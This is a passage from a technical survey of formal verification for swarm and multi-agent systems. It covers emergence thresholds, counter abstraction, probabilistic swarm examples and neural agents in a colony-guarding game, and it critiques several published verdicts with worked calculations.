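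A longer version published later, Lomuscio and Pirovano's *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, limits the probability of failure in an example where transmitters send messages over four channels while jammers try to block them. An attempt succeeds with probability 0.8 on a clear channel and 0.3 on a jammed one, and the receiver accepts at most one message per round. The probability of failing to deliver six messages in 45 rounds is at most 0.0026, for any number of transmitters and jammers. A short calculation by hand gives the same figure for the probability of fewer than six successes in 45 attempts that each succeed with probability 0.3. The worst case therefore amounts to one attempt on a jammed channel in each round.

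In another example, robots on a track should stop between positions 19 and 21. Some have sensors that may be wrong by up to two positions. These robots stop when they read 20 or more, then signal the robots without sensors to stop. At position 18, each sensor has a 0.2 chance of reading 20. If n robots have sensors, the chance that at least one stops the others too early is therefore at least 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which approaches 1 as n grows. The abstract model gives a limit of 1, which is correct for swarms of unlimited size but isn't useful for a swarm of three. For the same reason, the method cannot verify protocols that work only in swarms of limited size.

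The computation required can also grow exponentially with the number of states in the template. In the 2019 food example, with a maximum search time of three steps and food at most three steps away, the abstract model had 277,593 states and took 48 seconds to build. With both limits raised to four, the tool had not finished building the model after 150 seconds.

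## Emergence thresholds: robots that gather and agents that guard a colony

Some group behaviour needs a minimum number of robots. For example, fifty robots might be able to watch every corner of a large field when three cannot. The designer of such a swarm needs a property to hold only from some size up. In *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms* (2015), Kouvaros and Lomuscio define a formula φ as an emergent property of a swarm if there is a number t such that φ holds in S(n) for every n ≥ t. They call t an emergence threshold, and it need not be the smallest number that works. The emergence identification problem is to find a threshold for a given formula or show that none exists.

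A formula is true in systems of every size from its threshold up. A cutoff guarantees only that the verdict stays the same in larger systems, and that verdict may be "false". The cutoffs for the trains and the alpha algorithm also applied to every formula about a given number of agents, whereas a threshold is specific to one formula.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio note that emergence has no agreed formal definition. People usually mean a feature of the whole swarm that is hard to predict from the behaviour of its members. The 2015 definition considers only how a property depends on the number of agents, so an emergent property may be obvious, and it may concern a single robot. The trains' mutual exclusion, for example, counts as emergent with a threshold of 2. The definition also doesn't require the property to be irreducible to individual behaviour. The procedure derives every result from the description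 of one robot and its environment, so nothing it finds would count as emergent if the word meant "irreducible".

### Three steps to a threshold

The procedure applies to synchronous systems. The robots move on a square arena whose edges wrap around, and each robot reacts only to the set of actions performed within its radio range.

The method first builds an abstract model by counter abstraction, much as for the alpha algorithm. Because all the robots move at once, each step in this model has a list of moves, such as "some robot in state s turns left" and "some robot in state s goes straight on".

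The second step removes endless repetition. In one of Kouvaros's examples, as in the small template without a cutoff, each lap of a loop sends another robot into a dead end. The abstract model allows infinitely many laps because it does not track how many free robots are left. The procedure limits the repetition using the formula's temporal depth, the number of temporal operators nested inside one another. If the depth is d, repeating a cycle more than d + 1 times does not change whether the formula holds. The procedure therefore unrolls the abstract model into a tree and makes the tree finite by cutting off each branch where a cycle would repeat more often than that.

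The third step is to count how many robots each branch needs. Suppose all the unnamed robots start in state s, and a branch begins with one robot going left, one going straight on and one going right at the same time, which takes three robots. In the next step, one robot on the left must stop and another must carry on, while the robots in the middle and on the right make one move each. Only one robot has been counted on the left, so the branch needs a fourth, which must go left with the first. In general, each state l adds max(0, out(l) − in(l)) robots at each step, where out(l) is the number of different moves that leave l and in(l) is the number of states from which robots have just arrived. Here the sum is (3 − 0) + (2 − 1) = 4. The procedure takes the largest sum for any branch and adds the m named robots. If 4 is the largest and the formula names one robot, then t = 5.

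The last step is to check the formula in S(t). The formula is emergent with threshold t if it holds there, and not emergent if it fails.

### Why one check is enough

Every swarm of t or more robots can carry out every branch of the tree, and no swarm can do anything that the abstract model does not allow. Therefore either the formula holds in all swarms of t or more robots or its negation does, so one of the two must have a threshold. This procedure always ends with an answer, unlike the search for a cutoff in the alpha algorithm.

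The argument depends on robots sensing which actions are performed around them, but not how many robots perform each one. An extra robot can then copy robot 1, like the imitating agents in the first proof of 2013, without affecting the others. If robots could count, the extra robot might change their behaviour. For example, if robots halted only when an even number of them were signalling, the property "every robot halts" could hold for every even number of robots and fail for every odd number, so neither it nor its negation would have a threshold.

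Shadowing also limits which properties can become true as a swarm grows, though Kouvaros and Lomuscio do not spell this out. Kouvaros proves in his thesis that a larger swarm can reproduce every run of a smaller one. So if a property must hold on every run and a small swarm violates it on some run, every larger swarm can violate it in the same way. If such a property is emergent, it therefore already holds in the smallest swarm to which it applies. In these models, only properties that require some good run to exist can be false for small swarms and true for large ones. This is a serious limitation, because designers mostly want guarantees about every run. The alpha property did change from false with one robot to true with two, but only because that model counts neighbours.

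### The Beta algorithm: gathering into one cluster

The Beta algorithm is meant to gather robots into a group. In the simplified version that Kouvaros and Lomuscio use, each robot follows three rules:

- If it has just lost contact with a robot that none of its neighbours can see, it turns through 180°.
- Otherwise, if its number of neighbours has just gone up, it makes a random 90° turn.
- Otherwise, it moves straight on.

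The arena is 5 × 5, the radio range is one square, and all robots start in the same square. Because robots sense only sets, the model counts occupied squares instead of robots, so five robots in one square count as a single neighbour. This changes the algorithm substantially, because its rules depend on how many neighbours a robot has.

The property to check is that every robot knows it will eventually be permanently connected to every other robot, either directly or through a chain of neighbours. The formula names two robots and has a temporal depth of 2, so the procedure allows each cycle to repeat up to three times. Kouvaros and Lomuscio report a threshold of 16 for either the formula or its negation. The paper leaves the calculation to a separate file, and the thesis gives the number without deriving it.

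Both texts state that a model checker "would return false" for 16 robots, but neither reports running one. That check may well have been impractical, since direct checking of the alpha algorithm ran out of time at seven robots.

The verdict is correct, however, and two robots are enough to show it. Suppose one leaves the starting square going north and the other going south. After one step, they are two squares apart and out of range, so both turn back. When they meet in the starting square, each still sees only one occupied square, so neither makes a random turn. They pass each other and lose contact again. This can go on forever, with the robots connected after every second step and disconnected in between. In a larger swarm, the extra robots can move exactly as one of these two does, so the property fails for every swarm of two or more robots.

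The result is that a permanent cluster is not guaranteed, so the robots cannot know that they will form one. Kouvaros and Lomuscio's conclusion that the robots will not gather into a stable cluster is too strong. If all the robots leave the starting square in the same direction, they stay together for ever.

### Ants that cover a grid and robots that vote

Larger swarms can do better when the property concerns probability. An extra robot that chooses its moves independently could still copy another's, but it is unlikely to do so for long. In *Verifying Emergence of Bounded Time Properties in Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (2018), Lomuscio and Pirovano adapted the definition so that a property is emergent if, from some swarm size up, it holds with at least a given probability within a given number of time steps.

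As a swarm grows, it becomes almost certain that at every step some agent takes each possible action. Lomuscio and Pirovano therefore use an abstract model in which every possible action always occurs. A property that requires an event to have a certain probability is emergent if the event is more likely than required in this model, and not emergent if it is less likely. If the two probabilities are equal, they check the smallest swarm to which the property applies.

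They tried this on an algorithm for simulated ants that have to visit every square of a grid. Each square holds a number. An ant adds one to the number in its square, then moves to whichever of the four neighbouring squares has the lowest number, breaking ties at random. All ants start in the same corner, and each move takes three time steps. The table gives the number of ants that is enough to visit every square in time with the stated probability.

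| Grid | Time steps | 25% | 50% | 75% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 7 | 16 | 20 | 26 | 38 | 51 |
| 5 × 5 | 13 | 70 | 85 | 105 | 145 | 183 |

These are the shortest time limits for which the property is emergent. They equal the time one ant needs to walk to the farthest square and mark it. No swarm could be faster, and a large enough swarm will almost certainly have an ant on every route.

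The thresholds are higher than necessary because Lomuscio and Pirovano require at least one ant to take each possible route. On the 3 × 3 grid, an ant has eight equally likely routes of two moves, and at least 16 ants are needed to cover all eight with a probability of at least 25%. But two routes lead to each of the four farthest squares, so fewer ants may be enough to cover the grid. Listing the routes also takes a lot of computation. For a 10 × 10 grid, the tool took 3.9 seconds to establish that covering the grid in 31 time steps is emergent with a probability of 25%, but it ran out of time computing the threshold.

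A majority depends on proportions, so modelling robots that vote takes more than sets of actions. In *Formal Verification of Opinion Formation in Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2016) built an abstract model that records roughly what share of the swarm is in each state. They assume that the swarm is much larger than the group of neighbours each robot consults, and follow the average outcome of each round instead of every possible outcome.

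In their example, robots choose between two sites, A and B, where A is twice as good. Each robot alternates between exploring its preferred site and promoting it in the nest, and spends longer on both if the site is better. In the nest, each robot adopts the majority opinion among 25 neighbours. The tool took about 5 seconds to verify that the swarm always settles on A and that this is common knowledge (every robot knows it, knows that every robot knows it, and so on).

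This cannot be true for every starting position. If nine in ten robots initially favour B, the paper's formula gives a robot about one chance in six million of finding a majority for A, so support for A disappears in the first round. The verdict must be based on a narrower range of starting positions than the definitions allow, or on a model that differs from the printed one.

### Agents that guard a colony

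All the agents so far follow rules that a programmer wrote. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (2024), by Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, allows part of the template to be a neural network. Kouvaros was by then at the University of Limassol, and the other two were at the University of Kent. In this template, a network interprets the agent's situation, and an ordinary program determines which actions the agent may take and what happens to it next.

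Their example is a game in which a colony needs guarding. Each agent has between 0 and 4 points of health and starts with 3. In every round, each agent either guards or rests. An agent that guards loses 2 points. An agent that rests gains 1 point if another agent guards, but if nobody guards, every agent loses 3. An agent with no health left dies.

Kouvaros and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning in a colony of four agents, all using the same network. Its only input is the agent's health, and it has two hidden layers of four neurons each. Its output determines whether the agent volunteers to guard or can only rest. A volunteer may still choose to rest, so the game can unfold in many ways. Since health has only five possible values, the network is equivalent to a table with five entries. The experiment therefore tests the reasoning about colony size better than it tests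 the ability to verify neural networks.

Here the abstract agent from counter abstraction becomes a "zero-one agent" (each state has either no agent or at least one), which applies the network to every occupied state. The formulas can describe only a fixed number of steps, k, into the future, because the problem is undecidable for neural agents without such a limit. The limit also prevents false alarms, because k steps can use up only a finite number of agents, so some real colony can match anything the abstract model does in that time. For a property that must hold on every run, checking the abstract model therefore gives a definite answer, whether the property holds or fails.

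The first question was whether two agents can both be alive after k steps on at least one run. For k = 2, they can in every colony of two or more agents. For k = 3, 4 and 5, they can only in colonies of three or more. The property can be false for a small colony and true for larger ones because it requires only one run on which both agents survive. Once the check succeeds for three agents, shadowing extends the result to all larger colonies.

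The reason is simple arithmetic. In each round, a single guard loses 2 points and every other agent gains at most 1. Two agents therefore lose at least one point between them, while three can break even by taking turns:

| Round | Guard | Health of two agents | Guard | Health of three agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 3, 3 | – | 3, 3, 3 |
| 1 | first | 1, 4 | first | 1, 4, 4 |
| 2 | second | 2, 2 | second | 2, 2, 4 |
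| 3 | first | 0, 3 | third | 3, 3, 2 |
| 4 | – | – | first | 1, 4, 3 |
| 5 | – | – | second | 2, 2, 4 |

With three agents, health after round 5 is the same as after round 2. If the network has agents volunteer at health 3 and 4, they can repeat this cycle forever, although the method can prove this for only one value of k at a time.

The second question was whether the named agents survive on every run. In a colony of any size, they may not survive a single step, because all the agents may choose to rest and then all of them die. To guarantee survival, the designer would have to add a rule for choosing who guards.

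Although the game is small, several checks of the abstract model exceeded the one-hour limit, as did direct checks of a six-agent colony for k = 4 and 5. The unfinished checks of the abstract model leave no real doubt about the second question, because agents that die in the first round stay dead.

### Neural agents with memory

Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, remove the time limit but fix the number of agents. Their agents can use recurrent networks, whose output depends on both current and earlier inputs. The verification problem is undecidable in general, so their methods sometimes give no answer.

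To refute a claim that something eventually happens, they search for a run that returns to an earlier state without the event occurring, because the system could repeat that loop forever. To prove that something always holds, they look for a set of states that includes every starting state and that the system can never leave. If the property holds throughout the set, it always holds. In this way they proved that a recurrent network with two layers of 16 neurons keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart indefinitely.

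That task has only one agent. Hosseini and colleagues also tested groups of two and four agents that must spread out over a set of landmarks, but only for up to nine time steps. The running time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

Work on learned multi-agent systems has continued in 2026. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also deals with networks that have memory. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) instead replaces the networks with decision trees, which are easier to check. The trees only approximate the networks, so a proof about the trees may not hold for the agents that a designer would deploy.
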